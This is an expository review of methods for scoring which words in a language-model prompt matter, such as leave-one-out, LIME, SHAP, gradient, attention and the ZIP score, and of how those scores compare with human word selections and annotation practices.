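# Agreement between language models' word-importance scores and human judgements of which prompt words matter

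## Prompts, importance scores and human word selections

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a language model, and small changes in its wording can change the model's output. Researchers measure how much each word of a prompt affects the output, ask people which words matter, and check how closely the measurements match people's choices.

People add the instruction "Let's think step-by-step" to a question so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Someone who had to pick the most important part of the instruction might choose "think", because it names the activity, or "step-by-step", because it names the manner. Both tend to get high importance scores, but which one scores higher depends on the model and the task, so it may not be the one the person chose.

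*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the earliest figures on how the phrase "Let's think step by step" affects accuracy. On a set of arithmetic word problems, adding the phrase raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7% to 78.7%. The paper also tested fifteen other phrases. "Let's think" reached 57.5%, and "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which omits "think", reached 72.2%. "Let's think about this logically", which doesn't mention steps, reached 74.5%, and "First,", which shares no words with the original phrase, reached 77.3%. Each of these comparisons changes several words at once, so none of them isolates the contribution of "think". Scoring words one by one is an attempt to isolate it.

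### The basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Because people mark whole words, a researcher comparing their choices with a model's scores may first have to combine the scores of a word's tokens into one.

An importance score is a number, computed by an attribution method, that measures how much a word in the input affects a model's output. Some attribution methods use perturbation, which means removing or replacing a word to see whether the output changes. Others use values from inside the model, either its gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input) or its attention weights (how heavily the model draws on each token when it processes another).

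A score also depends on which feature of the output the researcher measures, so a claim that one word is the most important in a prompt is incomplete unless it names that feature. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replaced each word of a system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's message, with an underscore. They then recorded how much the replies changed in length, reading ease and closeness to a chosen topic. One of their example prompts is "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". Here "concisely" might greatly affect the length of the replies but hardly change their topic, while "Python" might greatly affect the topic but hardly change the length.

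A human rationale is the set of words a person marks as important for a task or as evidence for a label. A self-explanation is the list of words a model gives when asked which parts of the input mattered. The model generates this list as it does any other text, without anyone measuring the words' importance. Agreement here means the measured overlap between a model's important words and a human rationale. Researchers calculate it with several different statistics, and some call it alignment.

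### Plausibility and faithfulness

In an example from *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the model reads "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", and has to say how the second sentence relates to the first. The correct label is contradiction, and the human rationale is "Five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo selected "children" and "ten", Mistral-7B selected "Five children" and "ten children", and Llama-3-8B selected "children" and "playing", missing both numbers.

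Most readers would find Mistral's choice sensible and Llama's odd. They would be judging plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people find reasonable. The word lists don't show how faithful either explanation is, meaning how well it reflects what the model actually used.

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" and lists "Five" and "ten" as its explanation. A researcher blanks out both numbers and runs the model again. If it still answers "contradiction", even with no numbers left to conflict, then the answer did not depend on them, and the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose another model lists "playing", and its answer changes when the researcher blanks out "playing" but not when the researcher blanks out the numbers. People would call that explanation wrong, even though it accurately describes the model. A model can learn to rely on a word in this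 way if the word happened to appear with one label in its training data.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *ERASER* that comparing a model's rationale with a human one assesses its plausibility but does not establish whether the model relied on those words. They therefore measured faithfulness separately, by removing the words and checking how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for explaining language models, that the gap between plausibility and faithfulness has grown as models have become larger and more complex, and that a convincing explanation can therefore more easily miss what happened inside the model.

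People's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological work in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. A human rationale is therefore best read as a considered opinion about which words ought to count. It may not describe how the annotator reached a decision, and it does not describe how a model did.

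### Instructions, task descriptions and evidence

Words in a single prompt can serve different purposes. Suppose a prompt reads "Think step by step and decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first," followed by the two sentences about the children. "Step by step" describes how the model should work, "contradicts" specifies the task, and "five" and "ten" are evidence in the supplied text. Researchers have mostly studied these groups of words separately, and what a high importance score means depends on which group the word belongs to.

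Removing an instruction word doesn't change the correct answer. Kojima's arithmetic problems, for example, have the same answers whether or not the prompt tells the model to think, so any change in the output reflects how the model works through the problem. A person who marks "think" as important is predicting the model's behaviour and can't check that prediction against anything in the prompt.

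People's predictions about which prompt words matter can also go out of date. Someone who picks out "step by step" as the crucial phrase may be right about a 2022 model but wrong about later ones. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to several models, 25 times under each condition. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem unprompted before answering, telling the model to think step by step raised average performance by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. In a later page of advice for developers, *gpt 5.5*, OpenAI recommends leaving out step-by-step guidance on process "unless the exact path matters".

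With words that specify the task, removal can change what counts as a correct answer. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, studied descriptions of small programming jobs. One of them calls for a function that checks whether a list contains two numbers "closer to each other than a given threshold". Without "closer" the description no longer says which program to write, and a competent programmer would be as stuck as the model. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 such descriptions. They settled on four types:

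- properties, such as "all", "first" or "closer" (45.2% of the marked keywords);
- operators, such as "sort" or "compare" (27.2%);
- conditionals, such as the phrase after an "if" (25%);
- data types, such as "string" or "list" (2.6%).

The average description had 29.6 words, of which about 7 counted as important. Kou and colleagues use "attention" for all of the model's importance scores, including those not based on attention weights.

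Evidence words belong to a text that the model has to judge. Besides the sentence pairs, Fayyaz and colleagues used claims to check against encyclopaedia passages, and also used short biographies to sort by medical specialty. In one biography, "surgical training" and "MRCS", a surgeon's qualification, support the label "surgeon". Because the label is known, the annotator can check whether the chosen words support it. The rationale for the two sentences about children will stay equally valid however the models change.

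Even for evidence words, agreement between people varies widely. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement between annotators for three datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.84 for words that show whether a sentence is positive or negative, 0.64 for words that bear on whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for words that mark a post as hate speech. The comparison is a little uneven, because annotators of the first two datasets were checking words that a language model had proposed. Still, words like "excellent" and "terrible" are easy to spot, while what counts as offensive is more a matter of opinion.

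A result about one group of words is weak evidence about another. A model might match people closely on which words of a film review express its sentiment, but poorly on which words of an instruction drive the model's behaviour. These results would be consistent, because the people were answering a different question in each case.

### Proprietary and open-source models

Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service and cannot see its internals. GPT-4 is the usual example in these studies. The studies call a model "open-source" if anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training, as with Llama and Mistral. "Open-weight" is more precise, because a developer can release the weights but keep the training data private.

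Researchers need access to a model's weights to compute importance scores from attention weights or gradients. Without that access, they can only send prompts and observe the outputs. Kou and colleagues tried twelve ways of scoring words, based on attention weights, gradients or perturbation, and only the perturbation methods can work on GPT-4. Some of these, such as SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by deleting many different combinations of words, need so many queries that cost becomes a problem on a paid service. Deleting words can also damage the prompt's meaning or grammar, so some researchers substitute a similar word instead.

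Fayyaz and colleagues faced the same limitation. They could compare self-explanations with scores from attention weights and gradients for three open-source models, but had only self-explanations for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Their finding that GPT-4 Turbo agreed most closely with people is therefore based on the words it listed when asked, not on a measurement of which words affected its output.

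A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and access to these probabilities makes perturbation much more informative. A researcher can see that removing a word lowers confidence in an answer from, say, 95% to 60%, even when the answer itself stays the same. However, a model's owner can withhold the probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant quotes the error message that a request for them may return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Without them, the researcher must either note only whether the text of the answer changed or run the same prompt many times and count how often each answer appears.

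### From marked documents to prompts

People were marking words for machines well before large language models existed, at first to train better classifiers. DeYoung and colleagues trace the practice in text classification to work by Zaidan and colleagues in 2007. Annotators labelled a document and marked the passages that justified the label, and the training procedure then penalised a classifier for relying on anything else.

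Human rationales became a standard for judging explanations once neural networks were widely used and it was hard to see why a classifier had made its decision. Researchers built models that extracted a rationale along with a label, and compared the rationale with what people had marked, but each group tended to use its own data and measures. The ERASER benchmark was meant to solve this problem. It put seven datasets into one format, from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens to clinical trial reports averaging 4,761, and provided measures of agreement and faithfulness. In most of the seven, the human rationales are whole sentences, so the benchmark is a less direct precursor to the work on single words than it may seem. DeYoung and colleagues did not favour any one measure, and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

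The classifiers of that period learned one task in training and took only the text to classify as input. Large language models also receive their instructions and task in the prompt, so researchers could score those words too. Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 that a few words of instruction could have a large effect, but they compared whole phrases and did not ask people which words mattered. Kou and colleagues then built what they describe as the first dataset of programmers' word selections for code generation. Hackmann and colleagues scored individual words in instructions without human judges. They added endings with a predictable effect on reply length, such as "Give a detailed answer", and checked whether the score of the ending's highest-scoring word rose and fell with the effect of the whole ending. The two were positively correlated in every combination of model, data and ending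 they tried. The highest word score was usually larger than the effect of the whole ending, but with "Respond in the form of a long story", the whole ending usually changed the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies more than any single word in it did.

More recent work has moved towards longer texts and explanations that the models write themselves. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) studies transcripts of school lessons that a model grades against a rubric. It compares the sentences that large language models rank as important with SHAP scores from smaller pretrained models, and tests both by deleting the sentences.

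## What makes a word important to a model

Attribution methods define importance in different ways, so two methods can rank the same prompt's words differently without either being wrong.

### Removing or replacing one word

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the drop in some measure of the output when one word is missing:

score(i) = S(x) − S(x without word i)

Here x is the full prompt and S is a function that turns the model's output into a number. When a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, S can be the probability the model assigns to its original answer. If that probability is 0.95 with the word "excellent" and 0.60 without it, "excellent" scores 0.35. The score estimates how much the output depends on one word when all the other words stay in place.

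Longer outputs make S harder to choose, because two texts can differ in many ways. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call these functions scalarizers and compare six of them as part of a method named MExGen. One scalarizer is the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x)

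where y is the original answer and ℓ is its length in tokens. It requires the model's probabilities. The other five need only the text of the new answer, and use a separate model to judge how close it is to the original.

The choice of scalarizer affects the ranking considerably. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored parts of news articles by their effect on summaries from DistilBART, a small summarisation model. The rank correlations between scores from the log-probability scalarizer and those from the text-only scalarizers were only 0.43 to 0.58 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation between two text-only scalarizers that compare the meanings of texts was 0.91.

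Hackmann and colleagues, who measured properties such as reply length, used the size of the change and ignored its direction:

w(k) = average of |f(reply to the original prompt) − f(reply with word k masked)|

The function f might count the words in a reply. The study generated three replies for each version of a prompt and averaged the differences. A word scores 40 whether it makes replies 40 words longer or 40 words shorter.

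Deleting a word can damage a prompt's grammar, so Kou and colleagues also tried replacing words instead. BERT, an older language model trained to fill in blanks, predicts the most likely word for the position, and the code-writing model writes the program again from the altered description. The researchers then compare the new program with the old one using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. If BERT predicts the original word or a close synonym, the program may hardly change even though the word was essential.

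Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average over every token in the model's vocabulary, weighting each by how likely it is in that position given the rest of the prompt:

A(i) = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unspecified) ]

Here p is the prompt and r is the response. The model gives only the probability of each next token, but we can use Bayes' rule to calculate the denominator from those probabilities.

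Under this definition, a predictable word can't score high. The average in the denominator includes the original token, weighted by q, the probability that the token would be there anyway, so A(i) can't exceed −log q. If a model gives "step" a 95% probability after "step by", the last word of the phrase can score at most about 0.05, even if deleting it would change the output greatly. The score therefore estimates how much a token adds to what the rest of the prompt already implies.

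### Removing words in combination

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes different combinations of words and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The word scores are the weights w that minimise

Σⱼ π(zⱼ) · (w·zⱼ − S(xⱼ))² + λR(w)

Each xⱼ is a version of the prompt with some words missing, and zⱼ is a list of ones and zeros showing which words remain. The function π sets how much each version counts in the fit, and λR(w) penalizes complicated solutions. A word's weight estimates its typical effect across many such versions.

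LIME by default uses thousands of damaged versions of a text, whatever its length. MExGen includes a variant called C-LIME that uses fewer versions, about five or ten for each scored unit, and removes only a few units at a time. Scoring each word of a 30-word prompt this way would take 150 to 300 queries, compared with 31 for leave-one-out.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of word i in a prompt of n words is

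φ(i) = Σ_A [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] · [ S(A with i) − S(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of the other words. Equivalently, the Shapley value is the average change in S when word i is added, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty prompt. The values of all the words add up to the difference in S between the full prompt and the empty one, which isn't generally true of leave-one-out scores.

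A 30-word prompt has about a billion subsets, so SHAP has to estimate its values from a sample of them. Kou and colleagues used 50 altered versions of each programming description, a small sample for texts of about 30 words. MExGen uses a shortcut called L-SHAP, which removes only units close to the one being scored.

### Gradients, relevance and attention

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Gradient methods calculate how the output F would respond to a tiny change in those numbers. Kou and colleagues used two versions:

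saliency: sᵢ = ∂F(X)/∂xᵢ

Input×Gradient: sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F(X)/∂xᵢ

X is the whole input and xᵢ is the embedding of token i. Saliency measures only how sensitive the output is to the embedding. Input×Gradient approximates how the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the output keeps changing at its current rate. This assumption can fail badly when a model is almost certain of its answer, because the gradient may then be close to zero for every word even though removing one of them would change the answer.

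Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and shares its value out among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the input tokens:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 8 and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, those units receive relevances of 6 and 2. A token's score is the share of the output that reaches it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) group this method with the gradient methods in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, and warn that all of them rely on local linear approximations whose errors can build up over many layers.

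Attention weights need adding up before they can serve as scores, because a model has many layers, each with several attention heads that weigh the tokens differently, and the weights change with every token the model writes:

aᵢ = Σ (attention to token i) over the chosen layers, heads and steps

Researchers don't agree on which layers' attention weights to use. Kou and colleagues tried the first layer, the last layer and all layers together, and added up the weights either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code, which gave six attention scores for every word. Each score estimates how heavily the model drew on a word, but the information it took from that word may have had little effect on the answer. Shilpika and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, which found that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance and that very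 different patterns of attention can lead to similar predictions.

Zhang and colleagues use attention in another way, by changing it. Their method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), gives each token an adjustable number αᵢ that raises the model's attention to it. It then searches for the values that minimise

L(α) = −log p(y | x, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The left-hand term rewards importance scores that make the model's answer y more probable. The other term penalises raising attention everywhere (σ keeps each αᵢ between 0 and 1), so only tokens that help produce the answer should keep a high score.

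Changing a model's attention can change its answers. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 maths problems that a model had answered wrongly after misreading or overlooking a word, and raised its attention to those words. The model then solved 45 of the problems. The researchers picked the words by hand, so the experiment doesn't test the scores that ABO computes.

### Asking the model

A model's self-explanation, whether a list or a ranking, is not computed with a formula. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes self-explanations from attribution on the grounds that they justify an output but do not isolate the inputs that influenced it.

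The methods also differ in the access they need:

| Score | What it estimates | Usable on proprietary models? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal or replacement | Effect of losing one word while the rest stay | Yes |
| LIME | Typical effect of a word across many damaged prompts | Yes, with many more queries |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Average contribution over all orders of adding words | Yes, with many more queries |
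| Score of Shilpika and colleagues | What a token adds to the rest of the prompt | Only if the owner supplies full token probabilities |
| Saliency, Input×Gradient | Response to a tiny change in a token's embedding | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of the output traced back to a token | No |
| Aggregated attention, ABO | How much the model draws on a token, or how far extra attention to it helps | No |
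| Self-explanation | Which words the model lists when asked | Yes |

### The ZIP score

The ZIP score (Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation) measures how important each word in an instruction is by the effect of replacing or removing it. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no worked examples. The researchers who introduced the score in 2025 wanted it to work on both proprietary and open-source models. They applied it to four models and seven widely used prompts, and compared the scores with people's choices of important words. The calculation has five steps.

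1. Make several altered prompts for each word. Some replace it with a synonym, some replace it with a co-hyponym, and some remove it. Co-hyponyms are different members of one category, as "red" and "blue" are both colours.
2. Screen the altered prompts with two filters.
3. Run the original prompt and the altered ones on the same test items, and apply a disagreement function to each pair of outputs. For classification the function returns 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. For translation it has to express how far two texts differ.
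4. Average the disagreements and express the result on a scale from 0 to 100.
5. Run the original prompt repeatedly to see how much its outputs vary by themselves. A Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of values by their ranks, then checks whether the altered prompts cause more disagreement than that.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

ZIP(word) = 100 × average of D(output of original prompt, output of altered prompt)

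where D is the disagreement function.

In the researchers' worked example, the word "breath", as in an instruction to take a deep breath, scores 50 for classification and 7.5 for translation. The classification score means that half of the comparisons produced a different answer, for example four comparisons with disagreements of 1, 0, 1 and 0. In translation, four comparisons with disagreements of 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 and 0 would average 0.075, or 7.5.

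ZIP scores are easier to interpret when they rank the words of one prompt on one task. A changed label counts as complete disagreement, even if the model was already close to giving that label, while changing a word or two of a translation adds very little to the score. The scores for "breath" therefore don't show that it matters almost seven times as much for classification as for translation.

Averaging over the three kinds of alteration also hides whether a word's meaning or its exact wording matters to the output. Swapping in a synonym tests the wording, while swapping in a co-hyponym tests the meaning. If each kind of alteration counts equally, a word could score 50 because half the answers change under every kind, in which case even a synonym changes the output half the time. It could also score 50 because no answers change with synonyms, while three-quarters change with co-hyponyms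 and three-quarters with removal. The output then depends on what the word means, as a person would expect.

To validate the score, the researchers wrote 20 prompts, each with one word known to be key to the output, and checked how often ZIP and LIME identified that word.

| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 55% |

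ZIP was right in 75 of the 80 cases and LIME in 50. Some of these successes were ties, in which the key word shared its score with another word, so the percentages somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Each prompt counts for five percentage points, so the differences between models in the ZIP column are too small to mean much. The gap between the two methods is large enough to take seriously on GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but less so on Mixtral, where the difference is three prompts.

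A prompt with a single decisive word is the easiest kind to score. "Let's think step by step" is harder because several of its words may have similar effects on the model. ZIP's success on the 20 prompts doesn't establish that it handles such cases well.

### Redundant words

Suppose a prompt contains "Answer briefly and concisely", and either adverb alone is enough to get a short reply. Let S be 1 if the reply is short and 0 if it is long. If "briefly" is removed, "concisely" still produces a short reply, so S stays at 1 and "briefly" scores 0. "Concisely" scores 0 for the same reason. Leave-one-out therefore scores both words as unimportant, although removing both would produce a long reply.

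Shapley values give each word a score of one half. Adding "briefly" raises S from 0 to 1 if it is added before "concisely" and changes nothing if it is added after, so its average effect is one half, and the same is true of "concisely". LIME gives the same scores if it fits its formula, with a constant term, to all four versions of the prompt and weights them equally. The less weight it puts on the version with both words missing, the closer both scores come to 0.

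Shapley values can't distinguish pairs where either word is enough from pairs where both are necessary, although leave-one-out can. Take the instruction "Translate into Old English", and let S be 1 if the reply is in Old English and 0 otherwise. If the model needs both "Old" and "English" to get this right, removing either one lowers S to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1. The Shapley values are one half each, the same as for the two adverbs, either of which was enough.

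These differences affect any comparison with human judgements. If someone marks both "briefly" and "concisely" as important, their judgement will match the Shapley values but not the leave-one-out scores, even though the model and its behaviour are the same in both comparisons.

The ending "Respond in the form of a long story" usually affected reply length more than any one of its words did, which may reflect a real overlap between the words' effects. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that "long" and "story" both lengthen the reply, and that the model needs the full ending for this to happen. The scores fit the first claim better than the second. If the model needed every word, masking any one of them would remove the whole effect, and that word's score would match the ending's. A score well below the ending's suggests that the remaining words still produced part of the effect. Hackmann and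 colleagues propose masking several words at once in future work, which would help to test this.

### Harmful words and random variation

ZIP's classification score counts every changed answer, including a change from wrong to right. If removing a word changes 20 answers out of 100, 10 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the word scores 20 for that alteration, even though the model's accuracy stays the same. A word that consistently misleads the model can get the highest score in the prompt. Such scores measure influence, which is different from what a person judges when asked which words "help" the model.

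Random variation can also look like importance. Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Hackmann and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a lot of randomness. A model might write 100-word replies half the time and 120-word replies the other half, whatever the prompt says. Two replies would then differ by 20 words in half of all comparisons, so the average difference would be 10 words. Every word in the prompt would score about 10, even though none of them has any effect.

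Generating more replies does not remove this floor, because the formula takes the size of each difference before averaging, so positive and negative differences never cancel out. With a thousand replies the useless words would still score 10, though the estimate would be more precise. One remedy is to average the lengths for each prompt first and then compare the averages. ZIP instead compares the altered prompts with repeated runs of the original. Even then, a test with the usual 5% threshold will flag about one in twenty words that have no effect, unless the researcher corrects for the number of words tested.

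### How researchers check newer methods

Nobody knows the true importance of every word in an ordinary prompt, so researchers usually validate their scores by removing words, as DeYoung and colleagues did with rationales. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests. The disruption test blanks out the top K tokens, which should sharply lower the probability of the correct next token. The recovery test blanks out everything except the top K, and the probability should stay high.

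Using both the disruption and recovery tests is useful because they can give different results when a prompt contains redundant words. If either of two words is enough for the model to give its answer and K is 1, the scores fail the disruption test because removing the top word changes nothing, but they pass the recovery test because keeping only that word preserves the answer.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those, which saves queries on long inputs. To test each method, the researchers removed text in the order of importance it assigned, plotted the resulting change in the model's output, and measured the area under the curve up to the point where a fifth of the tokens were gone. A larger area means that the method found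 influential text sooner. MExGen had the larger area in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and PartitionSHAP was slightly ahead in the eighth, news summaries by Flan-UL2. On questions about encyclopaedia passages, with Llama-3-8B, MExGen's three variants scored 54.9 to 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5.

Plain leave-one-out, one of those three variants, performed almost as well as C-LIME and L-SHAP in nearly every case. Redundancy seems to have had a limited effect on its performance in these tasks. This may not hold for short instructions, where neighbouring words often repeat the same information.

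MExGen also outperformed self-explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary each model had just written. For Granite-3.3-8B, an IBM model, the self-explanations had an area of 9.5 on one dataset and 7.1 on the other, against about 19 and 17 for MExGen with log probabilities. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a larger model that the researchers could study only through its text. Its self-explanations had an area of 10.5 on one dataset, against 12.3 to 12.7 for MExGen, and 13.5 on the other, against 13.5 to 14.1. Part of this difference between the models may come from the scalarizer, because Granite's gap also shrank when MExGen used a text-only one.

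Methods that resemble these tests have an advantage on them. MExGen calculates its scores by deleting text, and the evaluation also deletes text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a scalarizer generally did best when the evaluation used the same scalarizer.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another bias, in tests that use a token's score as the probability of keeping it. If a method gives every token a score of 0.9, the test will keep about 90% of the input and the output will probably change little, even though the scores don't distinguish the tokens that matter. The paper proposes comparing methods at the same amount of retained information, and introduces Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention. This bias affects MExGen's curves less because they use only the ranking of scores and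 compare methods at the same fraction of deleted text.

Zhang and colleagues tested importance scores on prompts where the relevant parts were known in advance. They hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model for the password. Only the system prompt, the sentence and the question should matter, so the researchers measured the share of the total score that went to those parts. In 1,000-token prompts given to Llama 2 7B, the relevant parts made up 7.5% of the text. They received 12.2% of the score from Input×Gradient, 17.7% from TokenSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and 41.8% from ABO. At 4,000 tokens, Input×Gradient gave them 1.7%, slightly less than their share of the tokens. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and to common words such as "the" and "of".

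These shares make the older methods look worse than they are for some purposes. Tiny errors across a thousand tokens add up to a large share of the total score, even when the relevant words rank near the top. At 1,000 tokens, AT2, a method that works from attention weights, gave the relevant parts only 21.2% of the score, but still more than three times as much per token as the irrelevant text. Studies of agreement with people often use just the top K words, which depend only on the ranking.

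Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking directly by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and asking Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. With half the tokens deleted, the model answered 81.7% of questions correctly when ABO was used to score the tokens and 79.3% when Input×Gradient was used. With 95% deleted, the figures were 51.2% and 9.8%. Input×Gradient, the cruder method, was therefore almost as good as ABO at identifying the less important half of a document, but much worse at identifying the most important 5%.

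Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company which explanations seemed most faithful. The participants compared highlighted versions of news articles alongside DistilBART's summaries. On fidelity, 57% favoured a text-only scalarizer and 35% favoured log probabilities, although log probabilities had performed best across the automated tests. The participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlights, so they could not check what the model would have written without a highlighted phrase.

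## What annotators are asked when they pick important words

The 88 practitioners judged highlights produced by a method. In most agreement studies, people choose the important words themselves, and their choices depend heavily on what the researchers ask.

### Four different questions

A researcher could ask people at least four questions that would each produce a list of important words for the prompt "Read carefully and say whether this review is positive or negative: The plot drags, but Adams is superb."

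| Question | A reasonable answer | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which words would help you do the task? | "carefully", "superb" | Test people with and without the word |
| Which words do you need to do it correctly? | "positive", "negative", "superb" | Remove the word and see whether a competent person can still do the task |
| Which words are evidence for the label "positive"? | "superb" | See whether the word supports the label |
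| Which words do you expect the model to use? | "superb", "drags", "Adams" | Remove or replace the word and run the model |

"Carefully" might help someone who tends to skim, but the correct answer is the same without it. Nobody can do the task without "positive" and "negative", but neither word is evidence about this review. The name "Adams" isn't evidence either, but a model might rely on it if the actor appeared mostly in well-reviewed films in its training data. An annotator who knows that models pick up such patterns might list it.

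Annotators in the studies below answered questions about the person, the task, the text or the label. None had to predict which words would matter to the model, and an importance score can confirm or refute only that kind of prediction. So when a model's scores differ from people's choices, the people haven't necessarily misjudged the model.

### The ZIP survey

In the study that introduced the ZIP score, 15 participants picked the important words in prompts. They judged which words would help them, not which would change a model's output. They could choose up to three words per prompt from a menu of mostly content words (words that carry meaning by themselves, such as nouns and verbs).

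The words that help a person can differ, for good reasons, from the words that affect a model. Many adults work through an arithmetic problem in steps without being told to, so "step-by-step" may seem useless to them, although the phrase greatly improved an older model's accuracy. An instruction to take a deep breath might calm a nervous person, but any effect it has on a model must come from patterns in the training data.

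The menu for "Let's think step-by-step" had only three options, and participants could pick up to three, so their choices are informative only where they left something out. They also could not pick a word that the menu omitted, even if the model's output depended on it.

Fifteen people is a small sample for ranking words. If nine of them choose a word, the share is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 80%. A word chosen by nine people and one chosen by six could easily swap ranks in another group of 15. The survey can identify words that almost everyone or almost no one picks, but it can't reliably rank the words in between.

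Limits on the number of words are common, and they affect what people choose. Osuský, Javorský and Bojar (2024), in *InsBERT*, asked three annotators how much information a text would lose if a given word were missing. In early trials without a limit, annotators tended to select the main nouns in each sentence and the verbs that connected them. The researchers wanted only the most important words, so they asked annotators to rank at most 10% of each text, or about six words out of 57. They also considered asking for a score between 0 and 1 for every word, but found this too difficult for annotators.

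Limiting how many words annotators can pick forces them to prioritise, but it also hides how many words they thought mattered. Someone limited to three words from a long prompt may have wanted to list ten.

This study used ten texts from each of five genres. Agreement between annotators, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), averaged 0.39. It was 0.26 for literature, 0.28 for poetry, 0.33 for news, 0.51 for meeting transcripts and 0.57 for jokes. The annotators, the question and the limit were the same for every genre, so the differences probably come from the texts. Osuský and colleagues suggest that it is often clear which words make a joke funny, and that speech in meetings contains many plainly unimportant words, such as fillers and false starts.

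### Programmers marking task descriptions

Kou and colleagues took their 1,138 task descriptions from two public benchmarks, 164 from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP. The study's first two authors, both programmers with more than five years of Python experience, labelled the words important for solving each task.

The two labellers first read the HumanEval tasks and their solutions. They then marked 20 descriptions independently and reached a kappa of 0.68. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on the four types of keyword (properties, operators, conditionals and data types) and marked the other 144 HumanEval descriptions, with a kappa of 0.72. A third author, who had not taken part until then, marked all 164. Agreement among the three was 0.64 by Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two annotators. The first two labellers then marked the MBPP descriptions, reached a kappa of 0.73,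 and again resolved their disagreements. The process took 192 person-hours, or about ten minutes per description.

The two annotators' high agreement seems to show more than that they followed rules they wrote together, because kappa was already 0.68 before they had agreed on any types, although 20 descriptions is a small sample. The third author's markings also suggest that other programmers would make broadly similar choices.

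All three labellers were authors of the study, however, and its hypothesis was that models should rely on salient words, as programmers do, and not on trivial ones such as prepositions. None of the four keyword types clearly covers a preposition by itself. In "subtract a from b", the word "from" determines which number to subtract, but a labeller could include it only as part of a longer phrase. If a model gave "from" a high score, the comparison might count that against the model, even though the word is necessary.

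The labellers had also seen solutions to the HumanEval tasks before marking the important words. This probably helped them identify the words that a correct program depends on, but it may also have made their choices differ from those of a programmer reading the description for the first time.

### Evidence for a label

In text classification, researchers usually ask people to mark evidence for a label. They either give annotators the correct label or let them choose one, which affects whether the annotators are explaining their own decision or someone else's.

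Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose the label themselves. They point out that people often make mistakes when explaining other people's choices, and that a supplied label may fit the intuitions of some groups better than others. An annotator who thinks the review of Adams's film is negative overall would mark "drags". If told the review was positive, the same annotator would have to mark "superb" to support a judgement they didn't share.

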